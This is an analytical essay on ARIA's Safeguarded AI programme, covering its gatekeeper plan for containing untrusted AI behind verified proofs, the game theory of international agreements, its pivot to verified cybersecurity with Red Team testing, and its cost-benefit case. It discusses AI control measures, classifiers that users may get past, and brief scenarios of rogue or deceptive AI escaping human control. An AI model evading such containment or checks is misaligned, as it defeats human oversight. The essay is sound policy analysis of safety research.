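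Firms may also buy verified systems where unverified AI isn't an option. Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that people reasonably don't trust AI without such safeguards to balance a power grid. An operator that earns £60 million with its present methods would gain from a verified controller that let it earn £80 million, even if an unverified one, which it wouldn't use, might let it earn £95 million. His thesis favoured applications where unreliability was keeping AI out.

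This is the best commercial case for the programme, but the safety benefit is smaller than it seems. In these markets, verified AI would mostly replace cautious existing methods rather than the risky AI that other firms already use for other things.

### The agreement that adoption depended on

The original plan was for the world's AI companies and governments to change their choices together. In his thesis, Dalrymple hoped for a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees could defend humanity against rogue AI within 15 years, and could deliver more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value along the way. He argued that this consensus would make an agreement a Nash equilibrium, in which no party could do better by changing only its own choices.

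A simplified calculation, which is not the model in the thesis, shows how the numbers matter. Suppose that unrestricted AI, if nothing goes wrong, is worth 100 in total from now on, and that people value each year's benefits 5% less than those of the year before. (Dalrymple mentioned 5% as a typical economic rate.) If everyone waits n years and gets a fraction f of the benefits in the meantime, the total is

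100 × [f + (1 − f)/1.05ⁿ].

Dalrymple guessed that people in 2024 expected the verified route to take 30 years and deliver 3% of AI's value in the meantime. He hoped that after a successful programme they would expect 13 years and 6%. If getting the full value immediately is worth 100 and future value is discounted at 5% a year, the verified route is worth 25 on the first pair of figures and 56 on the second. A race to unrestricted AI with a probability p of destroying everything is worth 100 × (1 − p), so waiting is better if p is above 75% on the first pair or 44% on the second. A successful programme would therefore have made an agreement to wait attractive to people who saw much less danger in the race, though they would still have to think it very dangerous. The threshold is lower for people who care more about the distant future, and at a discount rate of 2% the 44% falls to 21%.

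Even players who prefer an agreement have to trust one another. Let p be 50%. If both of two players wait, each gets 56, and if both race, each gets 50. A player who races alone also gets 50, assuming the same risk and no extra prize, while the one who waits bears that risk and falls behind. Each therefore wants to keep the agreement only if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who go after hares if they don't trust each other. If racing alone brought a prize of 70, each would race whatever the other did, and both would end up with 50, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If p were only 10%, racing would be worth 90, and the players wouldn't want an agreement, a situation known as deadlock.

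Dalrymple thought chips could provide some of the missing trust. In his design, a second processor next to each AI chip would check large computations against rules the parties had agreed, without reporting to anyone what the chip was doing. If sensors detected tampering, millions of tiny fuses on the chip would burn out. Countries wouldn't have to know where every data centre was, but they would have to inspect every factory that makes advanced chips. He considered this feasible because production depends on a few bottlenecks, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

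### Why the programme stopped relying on agreement

By 2026 the people who had made this argument had largely given it up. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely", and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient instead. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that in everything he did from 2022 to 2025, he assumed that all the players with enough computing power to be dangerous would follow his method or an equivalent one. He no longer thinks this is politically feasible, although he still thinks the technical part could work.

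One of his reasons is a Reuters report from the end of 2025 about a large Chinese project to make chips without ASML's machines. He argues that the project ruins the game theory whether or not it succeeds, because China's leaders have enough reason to believe it will. It would also make his chip inspections harder, since they depend on knowing about every factory.

His other reason is that people fear AI less. He said coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but the perceived risk has been falling since about 2024. He believes AI companies' ordinary methods for making models behave well are working better than expected, and he now puts the chance of doom below 5%. In the simplified calculation, a 5% risk makes racing worth 95. At that risk, players would accept a delay of only about 14 months, even if verified systems could deliver 12%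 of the value in the meantime. Dalrymple said some players would prefer racing to having everyone magically slow down, which game theorists call deadlock.

The plan also had too little time. In 2022 he predicted that the method would take five to ten years, which some people thought absurdly fast. He now says it would have needed to be ready by now to prevent the release of an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

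These statements deserve weight because they count against the programme's founding argument, but they support the critics' conclusion more than the critics' reasoning. Hatfield-Dodds argued that verified tools would lose to general AI, whereas Dalrymple's case depends partly on optimism about how well AI is behaving, which many researchers don't share. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, still proposes that countries halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications. The proposal isn't evidence that governments would sign it. But if its view of the danger is right, those who would have to agree to a halt have misjudged their own interests, and new evidence could change their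 minds. Dalrymple accepts that a big enough warning shot might do this, but thinks it unlikely.

ARIA has also given up the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use means useful for both good and harm). According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, rapid progress has falsified it. The programme's applications area was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. If companies had kept their most dangerous models off the market, gatekeepers could have let them earn money from those models. Once anyone can use such a model directly, few customers will want the restricted version.

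### What companies and governments did in 2026

Later events partly contradict ARIA's statement. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get those capabilities in full. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Dalrymple described a similar arrangement for Anthropic's Fable. The public can use it, but a classifier (a second AI system that looks for dangerous requests) sometimes interrupts them. So companies do withhold some high-risk capabilities, even though they release the models that have them.

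This arrangement weakens the case for adopting the gatekeeper. In January 2025 Dalrymple said that most AI companies' safety policies amounted to a promise to stop if a model became capable enough to be critically dangerous, because the companies didn't know what safeguards would be adequate. He offered them a way to earn at least something from such a model, by containing it and using it only for verifiable problems. But when a model reached OpenAI's critical level for cyber capabilities, the company began releasing it two days later, with filters and restricted access. In the firm's calculation, the alternative to the gatekeeper's £80 million is therefore close to £95 million, rather than nothing, as Dalrymple had expected.

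A filter doesn't come with a proof, and users may find requests that get past it. But Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that combining broad safeguards with public access was the right trade-off for Fable.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, it doesn't forbid unverified systems or make firms pay for harm they cause to others, so the firm in the example would still compare 95 with 80.

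However, auditors could become customers for certificates, because certificates are easy to check. In the thesis, Ammann calls for research on how a company could convince an outsider that a proof is valid and applies to the system the company actually runs, without revealing trade secrets. This research could be useful under the accord, but no company has to ask for a proof.

The agreement between the US and China is closer to what Dalrymple considers possible. He thinks the two countries won't slow down together but could still cooperate against misuse. He would like both to stop publishing their most advanced models for anyone to download and offer them only behind classifiers. Each could then keep competing for military and economic advantage.

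At a summit in late September, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage mentions a limit on training or releasing models. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described slightly larger aims, saying he wants the countries to share good practice in testing advanced models and to keep human judgment in control.

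Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the United States and China to set up a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, but not comprehensive governance of AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be one trigger for a notification. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the countries allow.

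Trump and Xi Jinping gave little sign of wanting a slowdown. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. So far, then, Dalrymple has been right that a slowdown was out of reach but some cooperation was possible. But this cooperation falls well short of the limits on misuse that he had called feasible, and even further short of a world in which powerful AI acts only through gatekeepers.

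### Tools for frontier models instead of rivals to them

The programme's defenders can argue that verified systems no longer have to compete with frontier models, because frontier models will build them. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple gave this reason for cancelling the machine-learning area, saying he now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

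He also expected AI companies to welcome the programme's tools. They are always looking for hard new tasks on which to train their next models, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. If the models learn to use the tools, the tools become more valuable in turn. He called this "a win-win". (Whether the companies would build similar tools without ARIA is a separate matter.)

This reply changes the firm's calculation because the firm can use the same AI as its rivals and ask for a proof along with the code. It pays only for the proof and for people to check the specification, without giving up £20 million a year by using a weaker AI.

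Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals along dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A water company could replace its ordinary firewall with a verified one and would benefit whatever other companies or countries did, so no treaty is necessary. This is a big advantage over the original plan, and it answers Hatfield-Dodds's charge that the approach is uncompetitive, for software that people can specify well.

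The company may still buy too little protection, because residents would bear much of the cost if an attack cut off their city's water, just as society bears most of the £5 billion in the example. But the protection is now a modest extra expense on a product the company needs anyway, and a regulator could require it without the consent of other countries.

The programme gained this advantage by giving up much of its original safety aim. The gatekeeper was supposed to restrict what a dangerous AI could do. A verified firewall limits what attackers can do to one network, but it doesn't restrict the AI that wrote it, whose owner can also use it to run a business, persuade voters or design a virus. Hatfield-Dodds had said that verified tools were no substitute for work on AI safety. Since the redirection, he and the programme disagree much less about what such tools can achieve.

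The redirection also removed a safeguard. Companies could use the training methods to make AI more capable without making it safer, so Dalrymple had wanted to give £18 million to a single British organisation with unusually strong governance. A diverse board would have decided what to publish, with the sole mission of ensuring that the benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks. Under the new plan, ARIA will publish the tools openly, and AI companies can train on them to improve their models' reasoning without a board's approval. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the organisation's planned research was riskier than a proof checker.

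Secure software still serves part of the original aim in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, making civilisation more resilient to rogue AI, because it resists attacks from both people and machines. He now hopes that large numbers of well-behaved AIs will use the tools to prove things to one another and form a coalition against the rogue ones. A gatekeeper only works if people install it, so it was reasonable to prefer a smaller protection that they might buy.

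But the coalition works only if most powerful AIs are trustworthy, whereas Dalrymple designed the gatekeeper for an AI that might be an adversary. Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, secure software would still make some attacks harder, but the programme would no longer have a way to use them safely.

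## What the programme has delivered against its published plans

Ammann has until the end of 2027 to show that the programme's tools work. By autumn 2026, ARIA had funded a great deal of theory, started on the software, and twice changed what it planned to demonstrate with the tools.

### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple's original thesis gave an order for the funding calls but few dates. Theorists would start first. The first version, from February 2024, put the funding call on applications last. Readers worried that the tools might be hard to apply, so he moved it to second, where people who knew power grids or drug supply could tell the toolmakers what they needed. Machine learning would come next, followed by software infrastructure, interfaces and social science.

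He also said ARIA would judge the theorists by whether they built on one another's results and whether outsiders did too. The machine-learning institution would have to meet benchmarks written by the applications teams, and users in every area would review the interfaces. Cancelling one area would therefore also remove part of the test for another.

Each area was to end in a demonstration. Tooling was to produce software that let experts who aren't mathematicians model their own systems and join the models, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a grid model. Machine learning was to produce a trained controller that could run an important system, had proven limits on its probability of failure, and beat uncertified controllers in simulation. Applications was to end with an organisation keeping such a system in everyday use. Dalrymple thought that any one of these would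 make the programme valuable, and that all three together would reveal a path to safe transformative AI.

Later calls were more specific. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for infrastructure and interfaces. Infrastructure projects would last 27 months and interface projects 30, and ARIA would decide after 12 months whether each should continue. To finish by the end of 2027, infrastructure projects had to start by October 2025 and interface projects by July 2025, so all of these reviews should be due by October 2026. Their results would be some of the best evidence of how the software is progressing.

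| Plan | Deadline | State in autumn 2026 | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dissertation-length text defining the modelling languages | September 2026 | No public copy easy to find in early October; 15 of 22 theory projects active in August | ARIA, for the projects |
| Infrastructure and interfaces, £14.2 million | End of 2027, with a review after 12 months | Proof database at an early stage; no world-modelling tools to try by mid-2026 | Dalrymple, in The Cognitive Revolution |
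| £18 million for one machine-learning institution | Within the programme | Cancelled in November 2025; money moved to tooling | Ammann |
| First-phase applications: part-time teams gather requirements and draft models | Each project's own end date | Continuing to scheduled completion | ARIA |
| Second-phase applications: two to four full teams, leading to everyday use | Within the programme | Call for cyber-physical projects dropped | ARIA |
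| Verified cybersecurity components, £20 million | End of November 2027 | £22 million for eight projects | ARIA |
| Usable tools for modelling physical systems | End of 2027 | "On track" | Dalrymple, in The Cognitive Revolution |

Nearly everything in the table comes from ARIA and its current and former staff. They are well placed to know what ARIA has cancelled or paid for, but "on track" is a judgment by the man who designed the programme and still advises it.

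### How the plan changed

ARIA had funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the machine-learning award. In the interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, shortly before applications closed, that he would probably choose none of them. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

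Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had found the same trend across the last four or five models. He concluded that ordinary models would soon make a dedicated team much less valuable.

That was a good reason to cancel some of the work, but a weaker reason to cancel other parts. Language models have improved very quickly at proving programs correct, but they are less reliable at writing world models, as Djaffal and colleagues' test with simple games showed. The cancelled area also included methods for training the controller. In one, a checker looks for states of the grid in which the controller breaks its specification, and the trainers add those states to the training data. A general model might write the code for this, but somebody still has to run the training and find out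 whether the certified controller performs well enough.

The interview also leaves unclear why Dalrymple expected to choose nobody. He said only that the work no longer seemed worth £18 million, but weak proposals could also explain it. His 2024 thesis listed as an open question whether the UK could attract strong enough participants for this area. Outsiders would need to see the proposals to judge.

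The £18 million went to tooling. Dalrymple widened its scope beyond control systems to include software, hardware, groups of AI agents that people can audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge.

ARIA then reviewed the applications area. According to its programme page, it dropped the second call for cyber-physical projects but let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end, and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams had received first-phase funding by April 2025, and that Oxford researchers led two of them.

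In the first phase, for example, Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in biopharmaceutical supply chains. Their team built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, identified promising uses and began working with industrial partners. This is what the first phase was for, and the interviews will remain useful. But the second phase was supposed to turn such models into certified systems in everyday use, and most teams now have no obvious source of ARIA money for that step.

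ARIA said it made the change because the need for reliable tools was most urgent in cybersecurity and because companies were releasing powerful AI more openly than the programme had assumed. More open releases weaken the commercial case for a gatekeeper, but they don't affect whether a certified controller can run a power grid or a drug supply chain, which the second-phase teams would have tested.

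Dalrymple announced his departure as director in April 2026, some months after separating most of the theory teams from the main project. ARIA described the handover to Ammann as a continuation, since she had effectively been running the programme alongside him, and said that contracts, funding and tooling objectives would stay the same. By then ARIA had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, the US programme behind the hack-resistant helicopter. Few people know more about using formal verification against attackers, but her record also gives her a stake in the approach, so her support for the new direction is not an outside endorsement.

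Ammann's thesis followed in May 2026. On 20 May ARIA published a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity*, offering £20 million. It has since announced £22 million for eight projects. ARIA opened another round on 4 September, with a cut-off of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November, but warned in its funding notice that it might make no awards. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the funding on offer was £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

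### What the cybersecurity projects have to prove

ARIA says the eight projects range "from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices". The call for proposals requires each team that builds software (a "Blue Team") to produce a security-critical component good enough for real products. The team must state which attacks it is defending against and what it assumes, and back the most important security properties with machine-checked proofs. It must also make AI central to the work, so that it can prove things it otherwise could not.

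The following examples are illustrations, not ARIA's specifications. For a system that contains AI agents, a suitable theorem might be that whatever the agent does, nothing leaves the container except through approved channels. If email is an approved channel, the agent could still send a harmful email. For an Android component that opens pictures, the theorem might be that no file, however malformed, can make the program write outside its own memory. The team would also have to show that the proof applies to the compiled code the phone runs, because a compiler can introduce faults.

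The proofs can also be true and still miss the point. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay that presents ARIA's case for the call, gives an example from outside the programme. The team that develops the Lean proof assistant used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in nearly every computer, and proved that for every file x,

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

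The proof is impressive because the AI had no special training in proving theorems. But a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies the equation. The equation also doesn't cover files that the compressor would never produce, and an attacker might send such a file. A security proof would need another theorem about every possible input to the decompressor.

ARIA has planned for mistakes of this kind. The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, then a separate Red Team spends a week trying to break each system. In the last week, the building teams study the Red Team's report and choose the next target. The Red Team can watch development throughout, and no organisation can serve on both the Red Team and a building team.

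The pace is very fast by past standards. A team of four, the largest size ARIA expects to be typical, has 24 person-weeks to build and verify in each cycle, a little under half a person-year. The proof of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, took 11 person-years, not counting the work on tools. To finish a proof of that size in one cycle, each person would have to be about 24 times as productive as a member of the seL4 team. There is time for eight cycles between 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so members of a team that worked on a single proof throughout would need to be only about three times as productive. AI could plausibly provide a threefold gain, but a 24-fold gain would be much stronger evidence of a breakthrough.

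Teams that start later have time for fewer full cycles. A team that hears from ARIA on 30 November 2026 and begins in January has time for only five.

The call allows an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, or up to £1.6 million over eight cycles, which is around half of a typical grant. This will make the results harder to interpret, since £200,000 of computing may be a low price for a proof about an operating system but far too expensive for an ordinary app. ARIA could help by publishing the cost of each proof along with its size.

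The Red Team's testing time may be a weakness, since it has only one week, whereas hackers in the HACMS test had six weeks with the quadcopter's source code. ARIA expected three to six Blue Teams, and if most of the eight projects are Blue Teams, the Red Team has more systems to cover in the same week. The Red Team can use AI and prepare while the others build, but finding no vulnerabilities in such a short test would still be weaker evidence of security than the HACMS hackers' failure.

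Changing targets every eight weeks is another risk. It makes sense to choose more ambitious targets as AI rapidly improves, but a team that fails to verify a network protocol could spend the next cycle on something smaller and report a success. ARIA could guard against this by publishing every target before work begins and reporting failures too.

Even flawless components would protect against only some attacks, because the call excludes phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical eavesdropping on hardware. The attacks it does cover account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, according to the call's estimate. ARIA calls adoption by infrastructure operators and other users the programme's "ultimate test of success", a demanding standard for projects that end in November 2027. A company could start using a component by then, but it will have had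 little time to learn whether its engineers can maintain the proof through ordinary updates.

### The tools so far

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution in mid-2026 that the programme had so far mostly funded theory, and that there was nothing people could "go and play with" for world modelling. He expected programmers to put the theory into code in 2027 and to have some useful tools for supply chains, aerospace, drug manufacturing and power grids by the end of that year.

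The programme's proof assistant, Kolm, was at an equally early stage. He said that the code was on GitHub but was "very, very early". Kolm is mainly a database that many AI agents can use at once and that checks proofs as they build them. He designed it this way because he expects AI to be like "a million geniuses in a data center" rather than one enormous mind.

The main advantage should be speed. Suppose a proof about a grid has 100,000 steps, and an agent changes one that 40 others depend on. A database that records these dependencies can check only the 41 affected steps. Each agent would also work on its own copy, so nobody would have to wait for a central computer.

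Combining the copies is harder. If one agent narrows the definition of a safe frequency while another proves that a controller is safe under the old definition, Kolm will have to detect that the proof is out of date and request a new one.

Kolm's developers also plan to connect it to Lean. A mathematician working in Lean could use Kolm for part of a proof, and Kolm could accept theorems that Lean has already checked. This would save a lot of work, because Lean has a large community and library. However, anyone who relied on an imported theorem would have to trust Lean's checker as well as Kolm's, and trust that the import preserved the theorem's meaning.

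The timetable makes the programme hard to judge. Ammann defines success as convincing demonstrations on important systems and "a TA1 toolkit that makes those demonstrations possible" (TA1 is the tooling area). But the cybersecurity projects end in November 2027, and Dalrymple expects useful modelling tools only around then. According to the essay in SOTA Letters, teams can use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on", so they could succeed with Lean, Dafny and a commercial language model without using Kolm.

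That would still be good news for cybersecurity and would support ARIA's claim about AI-assisted verification, but it would not be evidence that the programme needed new foundations. To credit the toolkit, ARIA would have to show which proofs used it and how much time or money it saved.

### Money, papers, software and use

ARIA's published figures are budgets and announcements, so they don't show how much the researchers have spent. They are also hard to reconcile. The infrastructure and interface call was worth £14.2 million, the money moved from machine learning £18 million and the cybersecurity awards £22 million, a total of £54.2 million out of £59 million. That would leave £4.8 million for 22 theory projects, nine first-phase applications projects and the social scientists, or about £155,000 for each theory and applications project even if the social scientists got nothing. This seems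 too little, so some of the sums probably overlap, or ARIA's final awards differed from its offers.

Research papers are the clearest output. Capucci and Myers, for example, have published a method for joining certificates that other mathematicians can check. ARIA's list of theory projects also includes work directly relevant to the original gatekeeper. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham is studying supermartingale certificates, the kind that could limit the chance of a blackout, and Alessandro Abate at Oxford is working on formal certificates for AI agents. Both projects were active in August 2026. ARIA marked seven others as closed, though that may mean only that their contracts had ended.

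The software consists mostly of prototypes. People can already build models in CatColab, and the programme has produced an experimental language, alifib, and early code for Kolm. HASH has a library of supply-chain models. None of these amounts to the tool Dalrymple promised, which would let a grid engineer write a model and a specification and have a controller certified against them.

ARIA's programme page and Ammann's thesis give no example of a certified system in everyday use. The programme has more than a year left, so this isn't yet a failure, but there is no operating record to assess. The Red Team will carry out the first scheduled attack by people outside the teams building the systems. ARIA is paying for the Red Team, and under the call it will report to the Blue Teams and the programme's staff, so outsiders will give its findings more weight if ARIA publishes them in full.

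### The forecasts of 2022

When Dalrymple wrote the first version of his plan in 2022, he said it would take five to ten years (2027 to 2032). He recalls that Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, disagreed and thought it would take 30 to 60 years (2052 to 2082), though his recollection may leave out any conditions Leahy attached.

Neither Dalrymple nor Leahy expected a finished system by 2026, so its absence doesn't favour either forecast. A working gatekeeper by 2032 would show that Leahy was much too pessimistic. If there were none by then, Dalrymple would have been wrong, but that wouldn't show that the work takes 30 years.

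The redirection has made even this test less clear. If nobody builds a gatekeeper by 2032, Dalrymple can reasonably answer that ARIA stopped trying in 2025, and if a general-purpose AI builds one in 2029, Leahy can say he was estimating how long people would take. Delivering "useful tools" by the end of 2027 would meet the programme's timetable for software, but that is a much easier target than a method for using a dangerous AI safely.

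Dalrymple's 2024 thesis was already a little less optimistic than his 2022 forecast. In its model of international cooperation, he assumed that a successful programme would leave ten years of research to do. Counting from 2024, that research would end in 2034, two years after the end of his original range. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, since the later one covers everything needed before people could safely release unrestricted AI.

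### Prompt correction or moved goalposts

A sympathetic reader can see the redirection as ARIA working as it should. Dalrymple saw that AI was advancing faster than he had assumed and stopped an £18 million award before making it. ARIA said openly that one of its hypotheses had proved false. Many public bodies would have completed the competition because people had already put months into their applications. ARIA moved the money instead and let the first-phase teams finish their work.

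The financial ambition hasn't obviously shrunk either. The target in the 2024 thesis was a demonstration in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds, and in Ammann's it is hundreds of millions a year. The two can be consistent, since £300 million a year for ever, discounted at 5%, is worth £6 billion today. Dalrymple's own list of criteria had also mentioned hundreds of millions a year.

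The suspicious reading is better supported by ARIA's new plan to prove that programs handle their inputs correctly, which avoids most of the difficulty of modelling the physical world. ARIA moved to this easier problem before anyone had shown whether the programme could solve the harder one. Ammann also promises in the thesis to keep "recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier", and says that the most important applications will come after the programme ends. Both may be sensible, but together they would let ARIA describe almost any result as progress.

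Neither reading fits all the decisions. The case for correction is strong for the machine-learning award, because Dalrymple's reason directly concerned the work the money would have funded. It is weaker for the cyber-physical call. Faster progress in AI makes cybersecurity more urgent, but it should also help people model grids and supply chains, so it could equally have been a reason to go ahead. Part of the explanation is that ARIA's fixed budget couldn't cover everything.

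Some of the 2024 aims remain easy to test. At the end of 2027, ARIA can give its modelling tools to grid engineers or epidemiologists and see whether these users can write and combine models without help from a category theorist. It can also check whether an organisation uses verified software every day, although this would meet only part of the original aim of deploying an autonomous AI system behind a gatekeeper.

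The machine-learning demonstration may be the most informative one left. It needed only a simulation, not a treaty or a customer willing to take a risk. A first-phase team with a good model and an existing controller could use today's AI to train a new controller, try to certify it, and measure whether it outperforms the existing one. Ammann has asked whether progress will justify another applications call in 2027. ARIA could use that call, or an extension for a first-phase team, to run this test before the programme ends.

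## Whether it is a good high-risk bet

Even if the Safeguarded AI programme ends in 2027 having achieved little, it could still have been worth funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 lets ARIA give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. Whether the programme was a good bet depends on how likely it was to succeed, what success would be worth, and how much of that benefit Britain would have got without it.

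### The case for a long shot

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) assessed an early version of the plan that was far more ambitious than a grid controller. AIs close to human level would help people write a formal model of the world, from chemistry upwards. People would then use this model to check a powerful AI's strategy for ending the period in which someone could release a catastrophic AI. Dalrymple thought building the model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

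A post about Dalrymple's plan called it crazy, but called the problem "crazy hard" too and argued that "an unorthodox approach is preferable to no strategy at all". It quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubted Dalrymple's technical hopes but said he was unusual in having a plan that might be feasible if those hopes worked out. The post added that the plan's failure wouldn't destroy the world through an AI race. Dalrymple proofread the post and wrote much of its appendix, so it is a sympathetic account, but it also made serious criticisms. The plan had many parts that all had to work, and it required the major AI companies to stop developing larger models for at least a year.

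In 2025, Mitchell Porter commented under one of Baez's posts that he couldn't vouch for Dalrymple's programme being enough. But he admired it for staying relevant up to the point at which AI could escape human control, whereas he thought most work called AI safety had become short-term.

Many people were already working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, so the alternative to the programme was never "no strategy at all". A better argument for the programme is that it might succeed where that work fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary alignment methods have a 30% chance of failing. A project to refine them has a 50% chance of working, but mostly in cases where the ordinary methods would have been good enough. It prevents only 2% of the failures, which cuts the risk from 30% to 29.4%. A long shot with a 5% chance of working, whether or not the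 ordinary methods do, cuts the risk to 28.5%, more than twice the reduction.

The argument depends on the two approaches failing for different reasons. Arb Research's 2025 "shallow review" of technical AI safety offers some evidence that they would, though the reviewers say they aren't specialists and spent only about two hours on each entry. They estimate that more than 500 people do the mainstream work of adjusting a trained model by rewarding better outputs. This work assumes, among other things, that models can't easily deceive people without practice, and that training a model to do what people want also teaches it to avoid what they don't want. Guaranteed safe AI needs neither assumption, because a checker can verify work by an AI that nobody trusts. The reviewers also note that it doesn't require a way to get an AI to reveal everything it knows, though it does require a solution to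 the problem of "ontology", roughly how to match the terms of a formal model to things in the world.

But both approaches could run out of time. Kolly and Segerie thought that the world model would need AI more capable than a researcher who can publish at a leading machine-learning conference, and they expected AI at that level to be able to improve itself. On that view, the plan would have become possible only when AI was already dangerous. Since the redirection, the programme has also depended more on ordinary alignment, because Dalrymple now hopes for a coalition of well-behaved AIs, which will exist only if ordinary alignment mostly works. The portfolio argument therefore supports the 2024 plan better than the present one.

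It also supports only a modest bet. ARIA's £59 million over four years is about £15 million a year. If the 500 people in mainstream work cost £300,000 a year each (probably too low a guess for AI companies), the total is £150 million a year. Spending a tenth as much on something quite different is easy to defend, even if it will probably fail.

### What the chance of success has to be

Ammann's thesis aims for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Take £300 million a year for ten years, or £3 billion, and suppose that the programme produces either that or nothing. If p is its chance of success, it breaks even when

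p × £3,000 million = £59 million,

so p has to be about 2%.

That assumes nobody else would supply the tools. If AI companies would supply equally good ones anyway with probability q, the programme adds value only in the remaining cases, and the condition becomes

p × (1 − q) × £3,000 million = £59 million.

If q is 0.8, p must be about 10%. The required chance rises steeply as q approaches 1, and it is higher still if people value each year's benefits 5% less than the previous year's.

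| Chance that others supply the tools anyway | Chance of success needed | Needed with 5% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 39% | 51% |

Companies might also supply the tools, but later than the programme would. At £300 million a year, a two-year head start is worth £600 million, the same as a one-in-five chance of being the only supplier for ten years. So p would again have to be about 10%. If the programme were only six months ahead, p would have to be 39%.

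The programme's chance of success is linked to the chance that companies build their own toolkit, which makes the bet worse than it looks. The toolkit is most likely to work if AI becomes very good at writing proofs, but that would also make it easiest for companies to build their own. The calculation should therefore use the chance that companies do so if the programme succeeds. That chance could be 0.9 even if the overall figure is 0.8, and the required chance of success would then double to 20%.

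The £300 million is a target rather than a forecast, and it leaves out what users would spend on installing and maintaining verified systems. If those costs took half the benefit, every figure in the table would double. Breaking even is also a low standard for a fund with other uses for its money. If ARIA could expect £5 back for each £1 it spent elsewhere, this programme would need a 49% chance of success at q = 0.8.

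In the comments under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a supporter who had spent more than 20 hours talking with Dalrymple gave the plan a 10–20% chance of becoming a credible alternative to scaled-up language models within a couple of years. So even this supporter thought the plan would probably not achieve that in the time given. The estimate can't go straight into the formula, because becoming a credible alternative is different from producing useful tools.

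### Whether the tools would arrive anyway

ARIA itself gave a reason to think q is high. Dalrymple gave up on the machine-learning area because he expected many of the capabilities to "come online soon by default". The same may be true of the tooling area.

ARIA is supposed to fund only work that would be unlikely to happen without it. The case that a proof checker and a database for AI agents meet that test on their own is weak. Ammann's thesis opens by claiming that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. If so, an AI company that wants a proof database can have its agents write one. It also has a motive, because a proof checker is useful for training models. Some companies already train models to write formal proofs, including the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is on Ammann's reading list.

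ARIA's best answer is that better AI models hurt the machine-learning area but help the tooling. A specialised model has to compete with the next general one, whereas a modelling language becomes more useful as the AI that writes in it improves. This is a good reason to think the tools will be valuable, but to show that ARIA has to supply them, somebody would also have to explain why companies wouldn't.

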